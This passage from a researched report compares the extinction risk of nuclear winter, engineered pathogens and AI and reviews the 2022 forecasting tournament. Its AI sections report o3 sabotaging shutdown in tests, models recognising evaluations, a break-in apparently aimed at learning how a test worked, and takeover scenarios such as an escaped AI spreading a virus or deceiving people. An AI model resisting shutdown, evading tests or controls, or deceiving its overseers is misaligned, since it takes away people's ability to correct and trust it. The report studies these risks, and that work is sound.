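The deaths depend on what people do as well as on the weather. The team assumed that countries stop trading food, that stored food runs out in the first year, and that farmers divert to people half the grain they now feed to animals. Each country then gives as many people as possible just enough to live on, and everyone else gets nothing. If countries instead shared all their food equally, wasted none and gave people all the grain now fed to livestock, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. In theory,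 cooperation could therefore prevent most of the 2.5 billion deaths in that row, but countries may not cooperate just after a nuclear war.

Other omissions make the estimates too low or too high. The team left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, and crop damage from stronger ultraviolet light. It also left out most ways of adapting, such as hardier crops, greenhouses, and foods like seaweed and mushrooms.

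### How much soot would rise

The weakest step in the argument for nuclear winter is an early one, the estimate of how much soot rises high into the atmosphere. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018) simulated the war in the table's first row, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. Reisner's team works at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. They modelled the fires instead of assuming how much soot would reach the high atmosphere. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

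However, when the Los Alamos team simulated putting 5 million tonnes of soot directly into the upper part of the weather layer, they got cooling much like that in earlier studies. Both sides therefore largely agree about what soot does once it is high enough. They disagree about how cities burn, as a Nagasaki University working paper, *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), also explains.

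In a firestorm, many fires merge and their heat drives a powerful column of air upwards, which can carry soot very high. Hiroshima had a firestorm in 1945, but Nagasaki did not. Climate scientist Alan Robock and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, left out the heat that clouds release as they form, and stopped the simulation too soon. *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* tests a range of fuel loads and defends the wind speed and short simulations, but accepts that cloud heat needs more research.

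They also agreed that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, and argued that one was unlikely in the centres of Indian and Pakistani cities because concrete buildings dominate there. That argument is reasonable for those cities but doesn't automatically apply to wooden American suburbs, so it is a weaker objection to the estimate of billions of deaths in the table's last row.

In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found no average effect on the global climate if 10 kilograms of material burned per square metre of city. At 160 kilograms, with 100 simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations. Whether a regional nuclear war starves people on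 other continents could therefore depend on how much flammable material cities contain.

Forest fires provide a partial test. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 reached the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and made it rise further. This is good evidence that soot can rise this way, but those fires put up at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war in the table. The Los Alamos team also cites large forest fires to support its conclusion that major cooling is highly unlikely after a limited war.

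A newer University of Exeter study, which modelled a small nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia, doesn't settle the matter. Piacente (2026) reports in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia* that in the simulation the northern hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C in the first year, with drops of up to 5 °C in Russia and 4 °C in the United States, and that the disruption lasted about six years. About 40% of the long-lived radioactive material came down in the southern hemisphere. Jim Haywood, one of the researchers, said in the University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* that the study confirmed the global impact of regional nuclear wars. But the simulation began with 5 million tonnes of soot already in the stratosphere, so it can't show whether a war would put that much there.

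The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review that the US Congress requested in 2021, examines each step from the explosions to their effects on society. The committee of scientists did no modelling of its own, and its brief excluded radioactive fallout. It judged that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about how modern cities would burn and how people would behave, and that uncertainty accumulates from step to step. It did not estimate how many people would die in any particular war.

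The committee gave reasons to doubt the most extreme inputs. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the 4,400 in the table's last row, because it expected countries to use only about half of their weapons. It also wanted future studies to include a realistic mix of city and non-city targets. A missile silo in open country has far less around it to burn than a city does. But the committee warned that the real number of explosions could be considerably lower or higher than in its scenarios.

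Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that the researchers who expect severe cooling mostly work at universities and civilian agencies, while the doubters mostly work at weapons laboratories. A country's threat to strike first is less credible if it would starve even without retaliation, and Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in rejecting that conclusion. He may be right about the incentives, but they don't show which side is right about the soot. The Livermore researchers did find cooling when they assumed enough fuel. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

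### Who would be left after a nuclear war

Even if every disputed input turns out as badly as in the table's last row, more than a billion people could still eat two years after the war. The famine team used population figures from 2010, when the countries in its study had 6.7 billion people. In this worst case, 5.34 billion of them would have no food. The number of survivors is uncertain because the team didn't subtract the people whom the bombs had already killed, but the estimate would have to be wrong by more than a billion people for the war to cause extinction.

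Australia is the clearest case. Without trade, wheat would provide almost half of Australians' calories, and in the simulations Australian wheat yields held up well or fell only slightly. New Zealand also came off better than most countries. Both would probably receive many refugees, which could easily lead to food shortages or violence. That would kill people who might otherwise have lived, but it is hard to see why it would kill everyone there.

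Famine also tends to ease as people die, because those who are left need less food. The cold peaks in the first few years and fades after about a decade. People are also good at changing what they eat. After the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia ruined harvests in New England, farmers sold animals they couldn't feed and ate fish they had disliked.

Some experts put the upper limit higher. The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon has worked on nuclear winter for decades. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announces his upcoming lecture at Stanford University, gives estimates of deaths that range from none to the population of the earth. It compares the effects of nuclear war with those of the asteroid that wiped out about 75% of known species 66 million years ago, though it describes the asteroid's effects as more extreme. The remaining species survived without tools or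 stored food, and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that some scholars think some humans would survive a similar impact today.

Modern societies' dependence on many connected systems is a better reason for pessimism. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could send food prices soaring, knock out water and power systems, and overwhelm governments when people need them most. These failures would probably be deadliest in big cities. Farming or fishing communities that never relied much on imported fuel or a power grid would lose less. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

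### Engineered pathogens

In a war, disease can keep killing after the bombing stops, because infected people carry it to places no attacker has reached. But to cause human extinction, it would have to infect nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could do this on its own. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

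Even a disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would leave about 820,000 survivors. Remote communities could also cut themselves off, as some Pacific islands did successfully during the 1918 influenza pandemic.

Biologists might be able to make a pathogen worse than any that has evolved naturally. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two scenarios from other researchers. In the "wildfire" scenario, pandemics spread so fast that food, water, power and policing break down. In the "stealth" scenario, an infection spreads to most people before anyone shows symptoms, so warnings come too late for isolation to help. Both describe the collapse of civilisation, and extinction would require more. Other researchers he cites call extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely but don't rule it out.

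Several states once had large biological weapons programmes, despite the danger to their own soldiers and citizens. Before using such a weapon, a government would want to protect its own people, perhaps with a vaccine, and those people would then survive. The Biological Weapons Convention now bans these weapons, though a state could be working on them in secret.

Small groups with apocalyptic beliefs are harder to deter. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, tried to use anthrax as a weapon in 1993 and made nobody ill, even though it had money and trained scientists. But ÓhÉigeartaigh warns that advances in biology are reducing the cost, skill and equipment an attacker needs. AI may reduce them further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological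 weapons.

The most worrying possibility is an organism that could spread without people. Many of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would have the opposite form. They thought such bacteria would probably evade natural predators and the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. An isolated village could turn visitors away, but it couldn't easily keep bacteria out of its soil and crops. This comes closer than nuclear famine to a threat that could reach the last survivors. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and the biologists gave their warning early enough for people to decide not to make them.

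### Why racial violence needs another weapon

Racial and ethnic hatred would not by itself cause human extinction, because the killers normally want their own group to survive. People who kill with guns, machetes or fire also have to reach each victim, while others flee or fight back.

Hatred could contribute to extinction if it motivated someone to use a weapon whose effects spread beyond the intended victims. Escalation to nuclear war is one possibility. Biological weapons are another, and there is at least one precedent for racially targeted research. In 1998, scientists from Project Coast, apartheid South Africa's secret weapons programme, told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission about research on ways to reduce black people's fertility without their knowledge. There is no evidence that the programme produced a working weapon.

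A pathogen that attacked only one race would be extremely difficult to make, because most human genetic variation is found within racial groups rather than between them. Someone who tried to make one for racist reasons might produce a deadly disease that infected everybody, including the people it was supposed to spare.

### The argument from loss of control

The case for extinction by AI depends on the system's ability to plan. A famine can't seek out people in Australia, but an AI system with the goal of killing them, or with a goal incompatible with their survival, could work out where they were and what they depended on.

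Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who have warned about AI for many years, make the strongest version of the claim that AI could kill everyone in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI better than humanity at nearly every kind of thinking, will kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like today's methods. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give one of the most detailed replies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly.

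**AI outperforms people at strategy and research.** Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why human brains should be the best possible thinkers, especially since computers work faster and people can copy software. They compare humanity to a beginner playing chess against the best program. The beginner can't predict the program's moves but can safely predict that it will win.

Chess is a poor model of the world in some ways, because both players see the whole board and start with equal pieces. In a real conflict with an AI system, people would begin with nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that people can limit an AI system's power even when they can't match its abilities. Experiments also take time, however clever the experimenter is. These points make a sudden takeover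 less likely, but they are less reassuring if businesses and governments gradually hand over the factories and power stations because AI runs them better.

**AI pursues aims that nobody intended.** Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well, rather than by writing its aims into it line by line. The system may learn an aim that brought success in training but leads to different results later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured people who had children but produced people who invented contraception.

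Unlike evolution, though, AI developers can test a system, retrain it and refuse to release it. Most AI systems do roughly what their users ask most of the time. But good behaviour under testing is weaker evidence if a system can recognise a test, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to do so. Investigators inferred that the aim of the Hugging Face break-in was to find out how the test worked. Nobody had intended that aim, but it was very different from one that would require everyone's death.

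**AI could resist correction.** A system could try to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then finish its task, even if it had no fear of death. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly writes that a highly capable system might treat human oversight as an obstacle to get around.

Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, tested this in 2025. It gave AI models mathematics problems and warned them that they would be shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, even when explicitly told to allow it. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, repeated the experiment and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems. The model had probably resisted because it was trying too hard to finish the problems. That explanation counts against a drive for self-preservation,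 but it is compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which requires only that a system put its task first.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think safety has to depend on a system's aims. Companies can limit what it can access, monitor what it does and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other dangerous machines. They also doubt that anyone would give an AI system control over something important before it had proved reliable in smaller jobs. The Hugging Face break-in counts against this argument because OpenAI's controls failed, although people regained control. Early in 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* concluded that AI systems still lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

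Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would have little use for people and would have reason to get rid of them, because they use resources it could use for something else and might build a rival. In their illustrative story, an escaped AI spreads a virus that causes cancer, and people come to depend on AI for the cures. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions a less hostile version, in which a system alters the earth's environment for its own purposes and people die because it is indifferent to them.

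This last step makes AI different from the other dangers, but it also has the least evidence to support it. Unlike a cloud of soot, an AI system could learn from its failures and try again. It would still need machines, materials and energy, and people would be trying to stop it.

### What an AI system would need

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American policy institute, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by considering how an AI system could use nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate.

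They thought nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, even if an AI system could launch them all. An engineered pathogen seemed more plausible, though the system would still have to deal with people who were immune or isolated. In the most unusual scenario, the system would heat the planet with gases that trap thousands of times more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Enough of them could make it too hot for people everywhere, even on the remotest islands. But the system would have to produce the gases on an industrial scale without anyone finding out and shutting down the factories.

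Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon concluded that they could not rule out extinction by AI, but that it would be immensely difficult to bring about. An AI system would need to aim to cause extinction, control key physical systems, and be able to persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed. It would also need to be able to keep running without people to maintain it.

Today's AI runs on chips from a few complex factories, in data centres that need electricity, cooling and repairs. An AI system that killed everyone now would soon stop working because nobody would be left to maintain this equipment. A system whose goals depended on its continuing to run would therefore have a reason to wait until robots could do the maintenance. Meanwhile, people might notice the preparations, or they might build the robots themselves because robots are useful.

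The RAND researchers think a system would have to want people dead to kill everyone, because people are so numerous, widespread and adaptable that they are unlikely to be wiped out by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares think an indifferent system could also do it, much as builders can destroy an anthill without hating ants. The difference may be small in practice. People would fight back against a system that was making the planet uninhabitable, and it would then have to stop or defeat them, which would take enough physical power whatever its motive.

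### Measured physics and untested premises

Researchers know how to investigate possible errors in the nuclear models. They can survey the fuel in a city, burn building materials, track smoke from forest fires and compare climate models, and the National Academies committee recommended work of this kind. Better data might reduce the expected deaths by billions, but it could also raise them. Even the existing worst case leaves more than a billion people with food, so extinction would require something beyond the famine in the models.

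The argument about AI has no such upper limit. Everyone dies if all its premises are true, but if one is false, the result could be a broken product or a hacked company. Researchers can model the effects of 5 million tonnes of soot, but they can't do the same for a superintelligence because nobody has built one or knows what it could do. People therefore use comparisons, such as with chess and evolution.

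Both kinds of argument also depend on human decisions that are hard to predict, such as how many weapons a general fires and at which targets, or how much control a company gives an AI system it doesn't fully understand. The National Academies committee found human behaviour among the hardest parts of nuclear war to model, and decisions about AI are probably no easier to predict.

Researchers can test some of the premises about AI on weaker systems, for example by checking whether those systems pursue unintended aims or interfere with a shutdown. The results may not hold for much more capable systems, which could fail in new ways or turn out to be easier to control. Nobody can safely test directly whether an AI system could defeat humanity, because that would require building one that might.

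## Probability estimates by experts and forecasters

Any probability of extinction by AI or nuclear war is a judgement. The largest organised collection of such judgements comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its experts and its superforecasters both thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction by 2100, but the experts' estimates for both risks were seven to eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

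### Estimates before the tournament

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes. The median answers were a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 1% chance that nuclear war would. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute use these figures for comparison. For disasters that kill at least a billion people, the medians were 10% for nuclear war and 5% for AI. The AI figure was the same for both outcomes, so respondents apparently expected an AI disaster on that scale to kill everyone.

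The survey also asked about all wars together, including civil wars, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 4%, almost as high as for AI. Since nuclear war accounted for only 1%, respondents were probably thinking of other weapons, perhaps ones that nobody had built yet. The survey was informal, and people who travel to a conference about catastrophes are likely to be more worried than most.

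In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war. An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone, so it could include permanent control of humanity by machines. Including such outcomes probably raises his figure for AI more than his figure for nuclear war. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that many people cite Ord's numbers although they come from one philosopher. Karger and his colleagues wanted to know whether a large group would agree with Ord's estimates.

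### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts included 32 specialists in AI and 12 in nuclear weapons. Most of the others worked on biological risks, climate change or long-run risks in general. Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, along with a random selection of shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024.

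There were four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters discussed their forecasts with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and then revised them.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise their own a last time.

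Participants also had to explain their forecasts in writing, producing more than 5 million words. The organisers paid cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful. For short-run questions, they set money aside to reward accurate forecasts in 2024 and 2030.

A bonus paid once the outcome is known doesn't work for questions about 2100. Few people in 2022 would think harder for $10 in 78 years' time, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. For the long-run questions, the organisers therefore asked each person for their own estimate and for guesses at what the superforecasters and the experts would say. They paid bonuses for accurate guesses about the two groups' estimates, a method called reciprocal scoring.

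Reciprocal scoring is based on the theory that thoughtful people's answers tend to be near the truth, so anyone trying to predict those answers has a reason to look for the truth as well. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this depends on whose answers people have to predict. Someone who had to guess what a random New Yorker thinks about a difficult question might do best by saying 50%. The organisers mainly report participants' own estimates, which earned the participants nothing directly.

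### AI and nuclear war compared

These are the median forecasts at the end of the tournament. Catastrophe again means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple of superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 2.0 |
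| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6.0 |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was more likely to cause extinction. By their estimates, which risk deserves more concern depends on whether someone mainly wants to prevent hundreds of millions of deaths or to ensure that humanity survives. The experts rated AI as the greater risk for both outcomes, although only by 1.5 to 1 for catastrophe.

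The experts' figures imply that about 25% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, close to the 18% implied by the superforecasters' figures. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

The experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of a nuclear catastrophe differed by only a factor of two. But the experts' estimates imply that about 7% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, while the superforecasters' imply 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of nuclear conflict.

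In the expert column, the AI rows come from about 30 AI specialists and the nuclear rows from 13 nuclear specialists. Experts outside the nuclear field also put the probability of nuclear catastrophe at 8%, but they put nuclear extinction at only 0.19%. More than half of these experts were probably AI specialists. If 0.19% is close to what the AI specialists believed, they thought AI was about 16 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The superforecasters' ratio of five to one is easier to interpret because the same 88 people answered both questions.

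The tournament had no question about extinction from racial or ethnic violence. Forecasters who feared that ethnic hatred would lead to extinction could reflect this only in their answers on nuclear weapons or on extinction from any cause. In the closest question, forecasters estimated how likely each country was to be the first to use a nuclear weapon against another nuclear power or its ally by 2030. The superforecasters gave India and Pakistan 0.2% each and Russia 1%. The nuclear experts, only four or five of whom answered, gave India 0.9%, Pakistan 0.6% and Russia 1.87%.

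### Why experts and superforecasters disagreed

The median AI expert expected an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster expected one by 2060. The two groups disagreed much more about how AI would affect the world. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

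A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could completely replace human labour or transform the economy to the same degree. According to Hadshar, under this assumption the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because fewer people took this survey.) The experts' estimate was still six times as high, so different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only a small part of the disagreement.

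Other possible reasons appear in the written arguments. As in the wider debate about loss of control, participants disagreed about whether people would let AI run critical systems. Sceptics added that an AI system would have little incentive to go to the trouble of killing people in remote places, while some of the more worried participants imagined several AI systems fighting each other for resources and killing humans in the process.

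Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, had trouble persuading colleagues that recent progress was more than hype. In an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says he understands their doubt, because anyone who followed AI through the news would have seen 75 years of exaggerated promises. He thought that by 2022 people were underestimating AI instead, but he had little evidence that he could put into words.

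Much of the argument about nuclear weapons was over which events to count. Most forecasters said the base rate for a nuclear catastrophe was zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gave one or two events in 77 years. A third group excluded the Second World War as too exceptional, which again gave zero. One team wrote that such choices could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

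Some forecasters used the rule of three to turn a base rate of zero into a probability. Under this rule, if something hasn't happened in n years, its yearly probability is below 3/n (3.9% for 77 years) with about 95% confidence. Others listed near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and estimated how likely each had been to end in war. They had to decide what counts as a near miss, and some incidents may still be secret.

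Forecasters also disagreed about nuclear winter. Some thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. Some also noted that many nuclear winter researchers had campaigned for arms control, but one team admitted it was hard to tell whether this campaigning had led to their frightening models or resulted from them.

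### Months of argument and few changed minds

Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median for AI extinction fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The difference shrank from 5.5 to about 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high. Karger gives the change little weight. News about AI safety at the time could have caused it, and a standard significance test is unreliable here because forecasters who have read each other's forecasts aren't independent. The organisers conclude in their published paper that neither side "materially moved the other's views" (Karger and colleagues).

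Some exchanges made no progress. Karger recalled that when one expert relied on Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that it was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. On other questions, people changed their forecasts when someone pointed out a fact they had overlooked.

The format probably made persuasion harder. Participants exchanged written comments on an online platform. One recalled, in a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details. McCluskey complained that the tournament spread people's attention over 59 questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few points, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

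Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people looked for evidence to confirm their existing views, especially on questions where they could never be proven wrong. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. The first finding could also occur without this bias, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous after 2040 has no reason to make extreme forecasts about 2024.

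### People who rate every danger high

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Karger thinks participants may differ in how fragile they believe the world is, apart from any argument about AI. They may also differ in how they use numbers, since one person may take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and another one in a million.

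If most of the disagreement is of this kind, the ratio between estimates for two dangers is more informative than the level of either. Suppose one person gives AI 5% and nuclear war 1%, and another gives AI 0.05% and nuclear war 0.01%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100, but both think AI is five times as likely as nuclear war. A factor that scales all of a person's estimates equally cancels out when we divide one estimate by another.

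This makes the superforecasters' five-to-one ratio for extinction somewhat more credible than either estimate alone (0.38% or 0.074%). But the ratio would still be wrong if nearly everyone in the tournament made a mistake that affected only their AI estimates, such as exaggerating the danger of AI because it was new or dismissing it because earlier predictions about AI had failed.

### The 2025 follow-up

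By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk…* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Three questions were about AI performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. Across these four questions, the AI experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

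Neither group underestimated technological progress in general. Both were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than simply assuming nothing would change.

The AI results are only weak evidence that the superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are also too low, because the four questions covered closely related abilities and may amount to one big surprise. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and how likely they thought extinction was, so that accuracy gives little reason to trust one side more than the other.

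Faster progress also affects only part of the argument for extinction, since a system that wins mathematics medals may or may not be dangerous. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction was only 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. This suggests that if the surprises of the past few years had fully convinced them that AGI would arrive by then, their estimate would rise four- or fivefold and still be below the 3% that the AI experts gave in 2022.

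The superforecasters' ranking for catastrophe is easier to reverse. Their AI estimate would have to rise from 2.13% to just over 4% to exceed their estimate for nuclear weapons. Astral Codex Ten noted that users of the forecasting site Metaculus raised their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later. A proportional increase would put the superforecasters' estimate at about 5%. But when the institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, most had not changed their minds.

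### A second attempt to settle the disagreement about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to find out what might change their minds. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. These figures don't represent the views of experts or superforecasters in general, because the institute chose people for their disagreement.

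According to Karger, participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but they hardly changed their estimates. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. Even the best question would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

One of the questions that mattered most to the concerned group was whether two major powers would declare war on each other by 2030 and fight for at least a year. If they did, the group's estimates of AI risk would change considerably, perhaps because governments at war would rush to build more powerful AI. At least for this group, the danger from AI depends partly on human conflict, so a ranking of the two risks compares probabilities that are not independent.

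The sceptics' 0.12% estimate understates their concern about the long run. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. When the institute asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including AI killing at least half of humanity, the concerned group gave them a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement was evidently about when AI would become dangerous, although the longer-term question also covered more kinds of disaster.

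### Who took part

The experts were not a random sample of people who study these dangers. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has focused heavily on extinction, particularly by AI, so including this many attendees probably raised the experts' estimates. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

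Selection may also have worked in the opposite direction. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. If many sceptical superforecasters stayed away, the superforecasters' medians are higher than they would be for superforecasters as a whole.

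There is no good way to correct for all this, but anyone who uses the numbers can check whether the choice of group matters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether faster science is worth its dangers, does this for biological catastrophes. It treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for such risks while warning that they aren't necessarily correct, and its results changed a great deal depending on which group's numbers it used. For AI and nuclear war, the two groups rank the risks of extinction in the same order but rank the risks of catastrophe differently.

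### Very small probabilities

Few people have practice with probabilities below 1%. Karger mentioned an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She called herself an optimist and said about 15%. Someone who works with catastrophe forecasts would consider that extremely high.

Examples can help people estimate small probabilities. When Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Karger, he asked her how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the one in 50,000 he had in mind.

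But examples can also push people towards a particular answer. In the institute's survey of the public, the people who gave far lower estimates in odds had also seen a list of rare events with their probabilities. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number left, so they may have meant only "as unlikely as possible".

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* finds that between about 3% and 6% of the answers to the extinction questions were exactly zero, most of them from superforecasters. Taken literally, a zero means that extinction is impossible and that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, which is hard to defend for nuclear war or AI. A few zeros have little effect on a median, but they suggest that some of the tournament's most practised forecasters rounded a small number down instead of working out how small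 it was.

The superforecasters' figures don't sum to their overall estimate either. Their medians for extinction by AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural causes come to about 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. The difference could reflect dangers the questions didn't cover, such as a weapon that doesn't exist yet. Medians of separate questions also needn't add up, and forecasters may not have checked whether their own answers did.

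### Forecasts that nobody can score

Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting contests are poorly suited to predicting extinction. Feedback is slow, and it is hard to find earlier events that indicate who is right.

Reciprocal scoring rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers. It is a partial substitute for checking forecasts against outcomes, and it favours low estimates. The superforecasters who scored best gave AI extinction a median probability of 0.088%, and the best AI experts gave it 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts. These groups were small, with 16 superforecasters and five experts. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they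 may already have known from years of forecasting together. The method can identify people who understand what a group thinks, but they score well for predicting the group's answers even when those answers are wrong.

More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether anyone has used a nuclear weapon to kill more than 1,000 people. The superforecasters gave this a 4% chance and the few nuclear experts who answered gave it 4.5%, so the outcome will do little to show which group was more accurate. The forecasts differed more on whether Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will have been closer, but only about the arrival of AGI.

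Even humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which group is right. Humanity has a 97% chance of avoiding extinction by AI until then if the experts are right, and a 99.62% chance if the superforecasters are. If humanity does survive, someone who now thinks each group equally likely to be right should raise their confidence in the superforecasters from 50% to about 50.7%.

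## Experiments on why people rank the dangers differently

In most polls, people rank nuclear war well above AI as a threat to humanity, while the forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought AI was more likely to cause extinction. Psychologists have several explanations for why some dangers trouble people more than others. They developed most of these explanations by studying older hazards such as nuclear power, crime and disease, so applying them to AI often means extending results beyond what anyone has tested.

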